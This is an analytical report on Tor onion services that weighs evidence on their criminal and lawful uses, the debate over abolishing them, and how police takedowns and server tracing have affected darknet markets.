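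Even the $94 million may be too high. TechRound reports that in July 2025 Chainalysis identified one of the largest CSAM sites on the dark web, which had taken in just over $530,000 since July 2022. At that rate, it would take more than 500 such sites to earn $94 million in a year. One explanation might be that many shops take money for material they never deliver.

Payment data also leave out the CSAM that users exchange for free. Divakarmurthy and colleagues studied a Tor forum that Brazilian police had tracked, where 9,280 users viewed posts about 6.2 million times, an average of 673 views each. Drug buyers nearly always have to pay, so payments overstate the demand for drugs relative to CSAM.

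### How many Tor users visit onion services?

All of this evidence concerns people who already visit onion services. In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries*, Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020) collected data from entry relays, the first relays in users' circuits, to find out how many Tor users visit them. An entry relay sees the user's IP address, which reveals their country, but it doesn't see the destination. It can still distinguish visits to onion services from visits to ordinary websites because the two produce different traffic patterns.

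The data cover most of 2019. On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of Tor users connected to onion services. The share was 7.8% in countries that the think tank Freedom House rates as free, 6.7% in partly free ones and 4.8% in those rated not free. These are averages across countries, so Liechtenstein counts as much as Germany, and the share of all Tor users worldwide could differ somewhat. Lindner notes in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that some small, free countries, including Liechtenstein and New Zealand, have unusually high percentages but few Tor users.

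Jardine and colleagues used visits to onion services as a rough indicator of harmful use. The Tor Project objected that it is wrong to count every such visit as illicit. Dingledine had made a similar point for the project in 2014, citing human rights activists who use onion services to reach Facebook or to blog anonymously. Lindner agrees that not all onion sites are harmful, but argues from earlier studies that most of the traffic goes to harmful ones. The best known of these is the lookup study that Owenson first published under the name Gareth Owen, which also appeared in a journal as Owenson and Savage's *Empirical analysis of Tor hidden services*. Lindner's argument therefore has the same weaknesses as lookup counts.

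The objection makes a large difference to the headline figure of 6.7%. If 80% of onion visitors came for something criminal, they would make up about 5.4% of Tor users. If 40% did, which is roughly the share of distinct sites that are overtly criminal, they would make up 2.7%. Nobody knows the true proportion, so 6.7% is better read as a ceiling on the criminal use of onion services. Criminal use of Tor as a whole could be higher, because people can also use Tor to commit crimes on ordinary websites.

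The objection applies less to the comparison between countries. The harmful share would be the same in free and unfree countries only if visits to onion services from unfree countries were about 1.6 times as likely to be illicit. We'd expect the opposite if activists under repressive governments are among the main lawful users, as Dingledine's example suggests. However, a higher percentage in free countries doesn't mean that more people there visit onion services. Lindner points out that the overwhelming majority of Tor users in Iran, Russia and China go to ordinary websites, many of which their governments presumably block. These users lower the percentage, no matter how many other people in their countries visit onion services.

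### Where the measures agree

The search and login data both indicate that many people go to onion sites for CSAM, and the lookup counts, though flawed, are consistent with this. CSAM drew far more lookups and login attempts than drugs, but drugs ranked ahead in payments. Both results could hold if regular drug buyers return to a few markets whose addresses they already have, while CSAM users move between many sites and often pay nothing.

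The measures don't support the claim that most Tor use is criminal. Even if every onion visitor were a criminal, more than nine in ten Tor users in the average country would be using the network only for ordinary websites on a given day. Lawful uses of onion services are also hard to detect with these methods. Somebody who opens a newspaper's onion address from a link on its public website makes one lookup, types no search query and pays nothing. People who use a messenger built on onion services have no reason to visit Ahmia.

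## Which legitimate uses depend on hidden hosting?

An onion service hides its server, but its other features have little to do with hiding it. Visitors must connect through Tor, the connection has its own encryption, and visitors can verify from the address that they have reached the right server. The lawful operators researchers know about mostly want these other features, and they generally identify themselves on their sites. Many of these uses would therefore still be possible if Tor hid only the reader.

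### Whistleblower drop boxes

SecureDrop is software that newsrooms run to receive documents from anonymous sources. The *2025 Impact Report* from Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit that maintains the software, counts 67 newsrooms that used it that year. The foundation also reports renewed interest after Donald Trump's election to a second term, with ProPublica and the Associated Press reinstating their drop boxes.

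A source opens the newsroom's onion address in Tor Browser and uploads the files. The server gives the source a random codename to use when coming back for replies, so the newsroom never needs a name or an email address. It also encrypts each file so that it can be opened only with a private key stored on a computer that never goes online. A journalist carries the encrypted file to that computer to open it. According to the Tor Project's *SecureDrop*, sources can stay anonymous even to the newsroom.

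The *New York Times* runs its drop box openly, and the person who needs hiding is the source who visits it. The onion address still protects the source in ways an ordinary web page wouldn't. It doesn't open in an ordinary browser, so a careless source can't upload documents without Tor. The server can also sit in the newsroom's own office, so there is no hosting firm that a court could order to hand over records.

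### Onion versions of ordinary sites

News organisations such as the BBC and the *New York Times* have offered onion versions of their websites, and the Internet Archive set one up in 2024. Tor Project's *Some news from the Onionspace, December 2025* (2025) describes Onionspray, a tool that builds an onion version of an existing site with a few commands. Individuals also make onion versions of their sites. Martin Eve's *Going Dark* (2025) explains why Eve, an academic, put a blog about literature and scholarly publishing on an onion address. The blog wasn't particularly sensitive, but Eve wanted a copy whose hosting was completely separate from the original's.

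Large platforms have a mixed record with onion addresses. Facebook opened one in 2014 and announced in 2016 that more than a million people had used Facebook over Tor in a month. That number included people who opened the ordinary address in Tor Browser, so it doesn't measure use of the onion address. Twitter launched an onion address in March 2022, as Russia was blocking the service, and let it lapse about a year later.

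None of these publishers needs to hide, and a reader can open the ordinary versions in Tor Browser. For readers, the main practical benefit of an onion version is avoiding the blocks that many websites place on Tor users. *The future of private browsing...according to Tor users!* (pavel, 2026) reports on a Tor Project survey that more than 50,000 people completed. Broken websites were the most common complaint, at 47%. Of the people who made that complaint, 57% said that websites had blocked them or social media platforms had banned them, which is about 27% of all respondents. An onion version solves this for a site that wants Tor users, although the site could also stop blocking them.

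### Messaging and file sharing

Private messengers are the strongest case for hidden hosting. Briar, Cwtch and Ricochet Refresh make every user a host by turning each device into an onion service. Two people exchange addresses and their devices connect through Tor, so no company holds their messages or a list of their contacts. If the addresses revealed locations, any contact could find out roughly where a user was. OnionShare similarly runs a temporary onion service on the sender's computer, from which the recipient downloads files directly.

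These tools still depend on the Tor Project. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Ricochet Refresh announcement* (2026) told users they had until 1 September 2026 to install a version released after early June, because a change to Tor's protocol would cut off older versions on that date. Nobody seems to have reliable user numbers, and the makers of a messenger with no central server have no easy way to count its users.

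| Lawful use | Known scale | Who needs hiding | What an onion service adds to Tor Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower drop boxes | 67 newsrooms in 2025 | The source | Sources can't forget to use Tor; no outside host holds records |
| Onion versions of ordinary sites | No count of readers | The reader | Sites can't mistake readers for abusers and block them; a second address |
| Messengers and file sharing | No count of users | Both sides | Devices connect without a company in between |
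| Anonymous publishing | Unknown | The publisher | The server's location stays hidden |

People who defend hidden hosting usually have the use in the last row in mind, but it has the least evidence. The Tor Project suggests onion services for news outlets with readers in censored regions, nonprofits helping people under surveillance, and open source projects that want to stay fully anonymous. Of these, only the open source projects clearly need to hide their own location.

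### Most Tor users are readers

The 2019 estimate of 6.7% suggests that only a small minority of Tor users visit onion services on a given day. In the survey that pavel describes, respondents could choose several reasons for using Tor Browser: 53% used it to avoid surveillance by internet providers, 47% to avoid government surveillance and 44% to get around government censorship. More than one in five said that their online activity could expose them to criminalisation or violence. The survey was voluntary, as pavel acknowledges, and people who use Tor for crime had little reason to mention it. It is therefore good evidence that these motives are common, but weaker evidence of their exact shares.

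Governments have recently given people more reason to use such tools. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) describes governments of all ideologies raising new barriers to information. *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026), a summary of the Freedom House report by the VPN review site VPNLab.io, reports that conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries and improved in eight. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) documents that Russia is blocking VPNs, services that route a user's traffic through another computer, and having them removed from app stores.

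Iran had the largest decline. *Staying ahead of censors in 2025* (meskio and shelikhoo, 2025) describes a disconnection of a few days during the war with Israel in June 2025. The VPNLab.io summary describes a 20-day near-total shutdown after protests in January 2026 and a blackout of about 88 days that began with US and Israeli strikes in late February. TechRadar's *Iranians are resilient; they always find ways to speak* reports that use of Snowflake, which connects people to Tor through volunteers' computers, rose sharply from 22 January.

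By March, few services were reachable, and most circumvention tools had stopped working reliably. According to the Tor Project's *User Support Report for March 2026* (2026), its staff were recommending DNS tunnelling, which hides traffic inside the lookups that turn website names into IP addresses. About 13,400 people answered a Farsi survey on Telegram, and 12% said they had got online this way. Only people with a connection could answer, so 12% isn't the share of all Iranians who got online through DNS tunnelling.

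Onion services do little to help readers get around a block on a newspaper's website. Readers need Tor to open an onion address, and with Tor they can usually open the newspaper's ordinary address too.

Jardine (2016), in *Tor, what is it good for?*, tested whether repression goes with Tor use more generally. The study covers 157 countries from 2011 to 2013. It adds two Freedom House ratings into a repression score $R$, from 2 (Canada) to 14 (Uzbekistan), and fits a curve to Tor use per 100,000 internet users:

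$$\text{use} = a + bR + cR^2 + \text{controls}$$

The controls include wealth, internet access and education. In every version $b$ was negative and $c$ positive, so Tor use falls and then rises as repression increases. Jardine's explanation is that people in free countries have the opportunity to use Tor and people in very repressive ones need it, while people in between have less opportunity than the first group and less need than the second.

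Tor use through ordinary relays falls by about 23,700 per 100,000 internet users a year between a score of 2 and a score of 10, and recovers by only about 6,100 between 10 and 14. (These figures add up use over a year, so one person counts many times.) Use through bridges, which are unlisted relays that help people get round blocks on Tor, falls by about 166 and then rises by about 213 over the same ranges. Overall Tor use is therefore higher in free countries, while bridge use is highest in the most repressive ones, as we'd expect if people there were evading censorship.

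Jardine's conclusion that repression drives Tor use is plausible, but it rests on correlations between countries, and in the simplest models repression explains only about 5% of the variation in bridge use and 12% in relay use. The data also cover Tor as a whole, so they support the case for hiding readers but provide almost no evidence about hiding publishers.

### Should onion services exist?

Levine and Lynn, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, would keep Tor Browser and end onion services. In *Tor Hidden Services Are a Failed Technology, Harming Children, Dissidents and Journalists* (2020), they argue that onion services do enormous harm and protect dissidents and journalists badly, and that Tor Browser could protect the same people just as well. If they are right, ending onion services would reduce privacy only slightly.

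The premise about harm is the best supported. Levine and Lynn point out that abuse sites not only distribute images but also let perpetrators train each other and treat abuse as normal, and keep archives that hurt victims long into adulthood. The article also states that 83% of onion traffic involves child abuse sites. That figure resembles Owen and Savage's lookup counts, which are too weak to support such a claim. But the argument doesn't need it, because the search and login data already establish serious harm.

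Levine and Lynn call a system secure when breaking it takes more resources than the result is worth to the attacker. They argue that onion services fail this test against governments, and cite Playpen, an abuse site with more than 150,000 users. The FBI's takedown led to 898 arrests and the rescue of 296 children. Playpen's operator had misconfigured the server and exposed its IP address, so the case is weak evidence of a flaw in Tor, but a dissident who made the same mistake could be identified the same way. In *Onion Services in the Wild*, Tippe and Tippe (2024) concentrate on these practical ways of identifying operators and users because most earlier research had focused on the protocol.

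Under Levine and Lynn's definition of security, onion services can shelter abusers and still fail dissidents, because police have to divide their effort among thousands of offenders while a government may spend heavily on finding one critic. However, the traffic analysis described earlier requires a view of the traffic near the server, which a repressive government has at home but may not have in the country where the server is. Levine and Lynn's more modest request, that the Tor Project publish estimates of what it would cost an adversary to defeat the system, seems reasonable whatever one thinks of their other arguments.

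Most of the dispute is about whether Tor Browser is a good substitute for hidden hosting. Levine and Lynn suggest that a dissident could use it to run an ordinary website hosted in a country with freer speech, and that whistleblowers could reach newspapers' ordinary sites as securely as hidden ones.

The Tor Project's first argument for the onion version of a site is that encryption and authentication are built in, so no outside company has to vouch for the site. The traffic also never leaves Tor, so hijacked exit relays like those of October 2026 can't intercept it. But ordinary websites can get most of the same protection from standard web encryption, so the onion version gives a well-run newspaper only a modest benefit.

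The Tor Project also argues that an onion service is the hardest kind of site for an internet provider or government to detect or block. This adds little for a reader already using Tor but matters much more to a publisher. A server rented abroad still depends on a host, and the seizure of Autistici/Inventati's server shows that being in another country doesn't always protect it. In every version of the protocol, the property that would protect a dissident's server also protects abuse sites.

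Levine and Lynn argue that lawful operators of onion services have no use for anonymity, because they identify themselves and illicit operators don't. This is true of newspapers and probably of most lawful sites that crawlers find. But researchers can't confirm who runs a lawful site if its operator stays anonymous, and they rarely see messaging apps' addresses at all. The sample behind the claim therefore leaves out the people most likely to be counterexamples.

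The Tor Project could probably do what Levine and Lynn ask. It retired the previous generation of onion addresses in 2021 and could retire the current one in a similar way. If it did, newsrooms would have to rebuild their drop boxes, the messengers would stop working over Tor, and some abusers would presumably move to networks such as Hyphanet.

### The danger of a removal power

A narrower remedy would be for Tor's directory relays to refuse only the addresses of known abuse sites. They could start with Ahmia's blacklist of more than 46,000 addresses, which Ahmia publishes in hashed form so that people can check an address they know without getting a directory of abuse sites.

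Defenders of onion services object that any power to remove content will attract demands to remove more. In 2011, for example, the High Court in London ordered BT, a British internet provider, to block the piracy site Newzbin2 using Cleanfeed, a system BT had built to block CSAM. Russia is a harsher example, because the government used app stores' control over what people can install to have VPNs removed, which attacked circumvention tools themselves.

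These examples show that the risk is real, but not how large it would be for Tor. BT and the app stores are companies with assets in the countries that put pressure on them, while Tor's directory authorities are a small group of volunteers in several countries. That might make them harder to coerce, or it might expose each of them to different legal demands. Cleanfeed also kept blocking CSAM throughout, and people who think piracy sites should be blocked will not see the 2011 ruling as a harm.

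### Shadow libraries

Shadow libraries distribute copyrighted papers and books for free without permission. They are illegal in many countries, but many researchers value them, so people who agree that CSAM should be removed and newspapers should stay online can still disagree about whether taking down a shadow library would be a success.

Alexandra Elbakyan started Sci-Hub, the best-known shadow library for scientific papers, in 2011. A US court awarded the publisher Elsevier $15 million against it in 2017, and in August 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered Indian internet providers to block it. *Sci-Hub provides access to nearly all scholarly literature* (Himmelstein et al., 2018) found that Sci-Hub's database held 85.1% of the articles published in subscription journals. *Who's downloading pirated papers? Everyone* (Bohannon, 2016) analysed server logs from Elbakyan that recorded 28 million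 downloads in six months. About a quarter came from the mostly rich countries of the OECD, so the users weren't only people whose universities couldn't afford subscriptions.

Sci-Hub doesn't rely much on hidden hosting. Publishers know that Alexandra Elbakyan runs it, and it has survived mainly by moving between ordinary domain names while she stayed out of reach of US courts. Volunteers have also spread its collection over BitTorrent, so closing the site wouldn't remove the papers.

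Z-Library, which specialises in books, is a better example of what onion services add. In November 2022 US authorities seized its domain names, and police in Argentina arrested two people accused of running it. Its onion address kept working, and the library returned to the ordinary web a few months later. Hidden hosting helped students who used the library to read textbooks, but it harmed authors and publishers. Any tally of lawful and unlawful uses has to count the library as abuse, which would leave out much of the benefit to its users.

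### Why benefit is harder to count than abuse

Abuse leaves evidence that somebody has a reason to collect. Charities search for CSAM, police announce arrests, and illegal shops have to advertise to find customers. The lawful users with the most at stake try to leave no evidence, and when Tor protects them from arrest, there is no event to record.

The Tor Project's *How large is the Onion Space?* reports that onion services carried about 3% of Tor traffic in 2015 and 19% on 4 July 2024, but that the project didn't yet know what the traffic was. It could be messengers, Bitcoin nodes, file downloads or abuse videos, and the growth isn't evidence for any one of them in particular.

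Much of the evidence of benefit is therefore testimony. The fundraising post by arturom quotes an Iranian who would be "shut off from the world" without Tor and a stalking victim who uses it for protection. The post also mentions journalists in Afghanistan who share information using Tails, an operating system that sends its traffic through Tor. A charity chose these stories to raise money, so they are poor evidence of how common such cases are. They are also mostly about Tor in general, while the benefit of onion services is only what they add to Tor Browser.

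The most useful missing number might be how many news stories began with a document sent to an onion address. Newsrooms have good reason not to say which stories did, because describing how a document arrived could help an employer identify the sender.

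## Do police takedowns shrink darknet markets?

After most closures, total darknet market sales have dropped for a few days to a few months, then returned to their old level or passed it. The clearest exception is probably Hydra, a Russian-language market that closed in 2022. Researchers can estimate sales before and after a closure because buyers review their purchases publicly and often pay on a public ledger. The lawful uses of onion services leave much less evidence.

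### How a darknet market works

Most darknet markets don't sell anything themselves. Vendors post listings with prices, as on eBay, and buyers order through the site. Neither side can go to court if a deal goes wrong, so the market offers substitutes for legal enforcement. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) describes these substitutes as the main thing a market provides.

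One substitute is escrow. The buyer pays the market, which tells the vendor to ship and releases the money once the buyer confirms that the parcel has arrived. If they disagree, the market decides who gets the money. The other substitute is reviews, which several large markets have made compulsory. A vendor's reviews are tied to a username and usually to a PGP key, a cryptographic key for signing messages. If the market disappears, the vendor can sign a message with the same key somewhere else, and old customers can check the signature.

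Escrow also leaves the operators holding a lot of other people's money. In an exit scam, they shut the site without warning and keep the money. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Sheep Marketplace, whose administrator reportedly vanished with $100 million in 2013. The paper's payment data show Sheep receiving less than $12 million in total, so either the reported figure is much too high or the data miss most of Sheep's income.

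A partial remedy is a payment that goes through only when two of three parties (buyer, vendor and market) approve it. The market Evolution advertised this feature, but it didn't work as intended and few people used it. Evolution's operators left with the escrow money in March 2015.

### Measuring displacement

Displacement can be expressed as a ratio:

$$D = \frac{\text{sales gained by the other markets}}{\text{sales lost at the closed market}}$$

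The other markets include any that open after the closure. Suppose market A sells $300,000 of goods a day and markets B and C sell $100,000 each. Police close A, and a month later B sells $220,000 a day and C sells $120,000. Together they have gained $140,000, so $D$ is 140/300, or 0.47, and total sales have fallen from $500,000 to $340,000. If B and C together reach $500,000 after three months, $D$ is 1 and total sales are back to their level before the takedown. $D$ is above 1 if total sales have grown, and negative if B and C have lost sales too.

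The result depends on when researchers measure it and on what would have happened without the closure. If B and C had each been on course to add $10,000 a day in that first month, only $120,000 of their gain came from the closure, and $D$ drops to 0.40. This correction matters because darknet markets were growing quickly in the years that researchers have studied most closely, but it is hard to make without knowing the trend. The main studies don't report the ratio, but most of their results can be converted to it.

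### Silk Road and Operation Onymous

US authorities closed Silk Road, the first big darknet market, in October 2013 and arrested its operator. Soska and Christin collected 1,908 snapshots of 35 markets and estimated sales for 16 of them up to early 2015. They counted each review as one unit sold at the listed price. Because one review can cover a larger order, this gives a lower bound. They discarded "holding prices", which vendors set very high, sometimes in the millions of dollars, to stop orders when out of stock. They wrote their analysis code separately, and their totals always differed by less than 10%.

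Sales on Silk Road were about $300,000 a day in early 2013. Within weeks of its closure, Black Market Reloaded had made up much of the lost trade, and Soska and Christin believe that Sheep made up the rest. Both had closed by the end of November, but Silk Road's former administrators and vendors had already opened Silk Road 2. By late January 2014, total sales were far higher than before the takedown, so the displacement ratio had passed 1 in under four months. Nobody knows how deep the initial dip was, because the researchers' data has a gap around the closure and no sales figures for Sheep.

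Operation Onymous followed in November 2014. Police in 16 European countries and the United States arrested 17 people and closed several markets, including Silk Road 2, Cloud Nine and a market called Hydra, unrelated to the later Russian one. Soska and Christin found that total sales returned to more than half their previous level within weeks, and concluded that the markets withstood the operation quite well. The sales total is limited evidence for this, because if the closed markets had made half of all sales, the total could be at half its old level without the survivors having gained anything. They did see buyers moving to the survivors Agora and Evolution, but their data become unreliable from February 2015, and they cautioned that a full assessment would need a longer period.

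*Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) looked at Onymous more closely, using copies of five large markets that an independent researcher had collected. The data covered 41 weeks up to and including the operation and 21 weeks after it. Weekly reviews fell for about nine weeks, even on Agora and Evolution, which the police hadn't touched, so the displacement ratio was negative at first. Sales then recovered, and about two months after the operation they were roughly twice as high as before it.

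Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks later, and 8% after twelve weeks. Among dealers who had sold only on the surviving markets, the figures were 75% and 81%. The gap is far too large to be ordinary turnover, but some dealers who seem to have quit may have started again under new names. Buyers evidently kept buying, since sales doubled, though for a while they bought from fewer dealers.

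Décary-Hétu and Giommoni compared each listing's price with its price a week earlier and found no unusual change after Operation Onymous. According to a standard economic argument, drug enforcement works like a tax, because dealers charge more to compensate for the risk of arrest and users then buy less. Dealers might still have raised the effective price by sending smaller or weaker doses, which reviews and listings wouldn't reveal.

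Their data contain anywhere from zero to four incomplete copies per week, and they relied on broad trends without attempting formal tests. The nine-week figure is therefore approximate, and the doubling afterwards partly reflects growth that had begun long before the operation.

### Following the payments

ElBahrawy and colleagues covered far more closures, using Bitcoin payments instead of reviews. Chainalysis supplied data that grouped Bitcoin addresses by probable owner and labelled those belonging to markets. The data included 31 markets between 2011 and 2019. Of these, 24 had closed, about half through exit scams and most of the rest through police raids.

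After a closure, total payments recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three days. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users active on other markets was 85% of the number expected without the closure. About two thirds of the users who switched went to the same market, often the biggest one left or the one that already shared the most users with the closed site. The median user who switched had moved about ten times as much money as the median user who stayed away ($3,883 against $387), which helps explain how payments could recover while many users left.

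The nine-day recovery that ElBahrawy and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with the nine weeks that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found after Onymous. ElBahrawy and colleagues used a stock-trading indicator that compares 12-week and 26-week moving averages, which is better at detecting when a trend turns upward than when sales regain their old level. Their total also includes big Russian-language markets, whose users had little reason to notice a raid on an English-language site. A month or two is a safer estimate of recovery time after a closure that hits the leading English-language markets.

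The data support the idea that users regroup quickly and in one place. This also makes their movements predictable, which Dutch police exploited in 2017.

### Running the market before closing it

According to *Operation Bayonet*, Wired's account of the 2017 operation, police were used to closing a market and watching its buyers and sellers move to the next one. This time, Dutch officers secretly took over Hansa, a mid-sized market, and ran it for 27 days. During that time, in early July, the FBI took down AlphaBay, the largest market, without announcing it, and many of its users fled to Hansa. On 20 July the police announced both operations and closed Hansa.

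The Dutch officers had switched off the encryption of users' private messages, which let them read delivery addresses. IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018), a report from a network of drug policy groups, cites Europol's figures of about 1,000 transactions a day and 10,000 postal addresses collected. The police therefore oversaw about 27,000 transactions, mostly for drugs, to get this information.

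van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, studied where vendors went next. They had been copying the forum of Dream Market, which became the leading market, every day since 2014. New registrations there rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. The researchers took all 220 vendors who registered in July and August 2017 and looked up their usernames and PGP keys in a search engine that covered many markets.

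Half of the vendors had come from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa and 8% from both, while 40% had no traceable past. (The paper's text puts AlphaBay's share at 40%, but its chart and its count of 131 vendors with a history fit 50%.) About a third of those with a history had changed their username, their key or both. Van Wegberg and Verburgh conclude that many sellers gave up their reputations after learning that police had run Hansa. Vendors who do that have to win back their customers from scratch.

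The conclusion is plausible but not secure. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, which had received almost nine times as much Bitcoin in ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, so it would have sent fewer vendors to Dream Market anyway. Two percent of 220 is only about four people. More importantly, the study doesn't report how many new vendors lacked a history in an ordinary month, so we can't tell how many of the 40% were old sellers under new names and how many were beginners. The timing is better evidence, because the flow of vendors from Hansa stopped right after the announcement while the number without a history kept rising.

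The trade regrouped after the operation. IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost* reported that listings on the market TradeRoute rose from 14,914 to 17,816, and that two others grew by more than 20%. TradeRoute ended in an exit scam that October. Listing counts exaggerate growth in trade, however. On Evolution, average daily sales per listing fell from $85 to $19 in two months of 2014 as new vendors arrived.

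### Seizure, infiltration and exit scam

Exit scams close markets without police action, so they are a useful comparison for takedowns. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* compares the two using almost 1,150 weekly copies of 39 markets from October 2013 to November 2015. The number of vendor names fell by 627 after Operation Onymous and by 910 after Evolution's exit scam. Evolution was the largest market when it closed, so the bigger drop may reflect its size more than any effect of being cheated.

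| Closure | How it happened | What researchers measured | Size of the effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road, 2013 | Seizure | Dollar sales | Initial dip unknown | Under four months |
| Silk Road 2, early 2014 | Theft of deposits; site stayed open | Dollar sales | Sharp fall there, none at competitors | Sales fell until April |
| Onymous, 2014 | Seizure | Reviews on five markets | Fall even on untouched markets | About nine weeks |
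| Evolution, 2015 | Exit scam | Vendor names on 39 markets | 910 fewer (627 after Onymous) | Not comparable |
| Hansa, 2017 | Infiltration, then seizure | New vendors on Dream Market | 40% had no traceable past | Study ended after six weeks |
| 24 closures, 2013–2019 | Mixed | Bitcoin payments | Brief drop in the total | Nine days on average |

A theft on one market seems to make people distrust that market, whereas Onymous briefly frightened people away from the others too. Both also made buyers and sellers more cautious about what they traded. Cannabis usually carries lighter penalties, and Soska and Christin saw it rise to as much as half of all sales after each of four shocks, two of them police operations and two involving scams or thefts. The mix of products took two or three months to return to normal.

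Infiltration probably damages trust the most, since users can't know whether the market they flee to is also under police control. But the evidence comes from one operation over six weeks. Seizures and infiltrations also give police the market's records, which they don't get from an exit scam.

### Hydra, Archetyp and TorNado

German police shut Hydra's servers in 2022 and seized about €23 million in Bitcoin, according to The Verge Today's *International police dark web monopoly market bust*. Hydra was already second only to AlphaBay in ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, which end in 2019. Chainalysis estimated that darknet markets and fraud shops, which sell stolen data, took in about $3.1 billion in 2021 and about $1.5 billion in 2022. The 2025 figure of nearly $2.6 billion is still below the 2021 figure, but it excludes fraud shops, so the real gap is smaller.

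Hydra's closure affected the yearly totals more visibly than any other, probably because Hydra had dominated Russian-language trade and its users had no comparable market to move to. ElBahrawy and colleagues had observed that users of closed English-language markets rarely moved to Russian ones, probably because of language and geography. The same barriers would discourage Hydra's users from moving to English-language markets. If this is right, takedowns reduce trade most when they remove a near-monopoly. New Russian-language markets eventually took over Hydra's trade, so even this effect faded.

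The takedown of Archetyp followed the usual pattern. HSToday's *Europe-Wide Takedown Hits Longest-Standing Dark Web Drug Market, Europol Says* reports that about 300 officers took part across Europe between 11 and 13 June 2025, and that police arrested the administrator in Spain. Europol said the market had more than 600,000 users and over €250 million in transactions, according to CryptoNewz's *Archetyp Market Shut Down in Europol Raid*.

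In *An archetypal drug market*, Fares followed forum discussions after the Archetyp takedown. Vendors reappeared within hours, posted signed messages to prove who they were, and moved mainly to two other markets, Abacus and TorZon. Within 48 hours, a fake "Archetyp V2" opened to steal from confused users. The newcomers overloaded Abacus, which disappeared within weeks in what many users took to be an exit scam, and TorZon then grew. This is good evidence of how fast sellers can regroup, but it doesn't establish what fraction of Archetyp's trade survived, because Fares gives no sales figures and the forums show only vendors who chose to announce themselves.

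Since then, police have put more effort into a second stage, pursuing individual vendors and buyers. Operation TorNado ran from May 2025 to October 2026 and led to 354 arrests (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). It targeted people who had traded on Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door, which were already offline, and users of forums, single-vendor shops and encrypted messengers. *Darknet-Razzia* (Frank, 2026) puts the seizures at over $234 million. The United States made 132 of the arrests and seized more than 4.8 tonnes of drugs. Finland made only one arrest but questioned 159 people.

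TorNado is the latest of five such operations. *Blow against Dark Web* (Riehle, 2020) reports 179 arrests in 2020, Eurojust's *150 arrested dark web drug bust police seize EUR 26 million* reports 150 in 2021, and Notes de Seguretat's *270 arrested in a global operation against the dark web* reports 288 in 2023 and 270 in 2025. With TorNado, the total is 1,241 arrests in about six years. The US government estimated that AlphaBay alone had some 40,000 vendors. Even if everyone arrested had been a vendor there, they would make up only about 3% of that number.

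That comparison understates the deterrent for big sellers, whom police deliberately target. Soska and Christin found that a few vendors made very large sums while most took in less than $10,000 over the whole study, so arresting a few hundred of the biggest sellers could remove a large share of supply. Nobody has yet measured whether such arrests have that effect. Their effects do last longer than those of seizing a homepage, because a seller in prison can't open an account on the next market.

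### Which effects lasted

Darknet drug sales were an estimated $170 million to $300 million a year in early 2016, according to a study that ElBahrawy and colleagues cite. The 2025 figure of nearly $2.6 billion is roughly nine to fifteen times as high. The two estimates use different methods and cover different markets, but a decade of takedowns clearly hasn't stopped the trade from growing. The trade might have grown faster without them, and no study has a comparison group that could settle this.

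Takedowns may have changed the structure of the trade more than its size. Piracy Monitor's *Europol* summarises the section on darknet markets in Europol's 2026 threat assessment, published in April. General-purpose markets have shown signs of shrinking, because users move after each takedown to sites that no longer have time to become large. Smaller platforms are gaining ground, and many of them specialise in tools and services for fraud. Zorz reports that Europol also lists the rapid replacement of closed markets as a current trend.

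This seems to conflict with Chainalysis's finding, summarised in *From fentanyl to fraud on chain activity highlights illicit market evolution*, that darknet market activity rose in 2025. Both can be true if the trade is spreading over more sites, or if most of the growth is in Russian-language markets that European police rarely reach. Smaller markets have fewer reviews and less escrow money to steal, but police have more of them to find.

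All these totals are incomplete. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), also from Chainalysis, describes darknet sales as still mostly in Bitcoin, but payments in Monero, a currency designed to hide who paid whom, are much harder to trace, so a tracing firm will tend to undercount them. Archetyp accepted only Monero, so its closure would barely show up in payment data, and vendors who moved from there to a market that takes Bitcoin would look like new trade. The studies that count reviews avoid this problem, but they stop a few weeks or months after the closure.

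The largest gap is trade that leaves the markets altogether. CryptoNewz quotes TRM Labs, another blockchain-tracing firm, as saying that operators are shifting to peer-to-peer channels such as Telegram and Signal, where there are no public listings to copy and no compulsory reviews. Some sellers use both markets and messaging apps. BushidoToken's *UK Cybercrime Journal* (2026) describes two Cambridgeshire dealers with a Telegram channel that investigators linked to at least 570 sales on Nemesis. A study of market data would show those sales ending when Nemesis closed, even if the pair had kept supplying the same customers through Telegram.

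## What has worked against other abuse on anonymity networks?

Police, search engines and governments have made some kinds of abuse harder to reach or riskier to take part in, but where researchers have measured the effect, it mostly lasted weeks or months. Nobody has measured whether any intervention reduced the total amount of CSAM that people watch. Researchers can count drug buyers' reviews after a market closes, but users of abuse sites leave nothing similar, so police report what they can count, such as suspects, arrests and children protected.

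### Finding the server

Two of the best-known cases began with a mistake by the operator. Playpen's operator misconfigured the server and exposed its IP address. Welcome to Video, a CSAM site that a man in South Korea ran until 2018, exposed its server's IP address in the source code of its pages. Police can also trace who pays for a rented server, go undercover among a site's staff, or exploit a flaw in the site's software so that the server contacts them outside Tor. None of these methods breaks Tor, and a careful operator can avoid some of them.

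Traffic analysis can work even against an operator who makes no mistakes, but it requires seeing a lot of the internet's traffic. Lee and colleagues located their own test servers this way and also examined whether a real network operator could do it at scale. In their simulation of internet routes, one of the 14 largest providers could, on average, see traffic in at least one direction for 95% of onion services. The simulation put one service in every network, because nobody knows where the real ones are. In their tests, a router that retails for about $40,000 recorded the necessary data for 100,000 addresses without dropping any traffic. They estimate that only about 30,000 onion services get heavy use, so the equipment isn't the obstacle.

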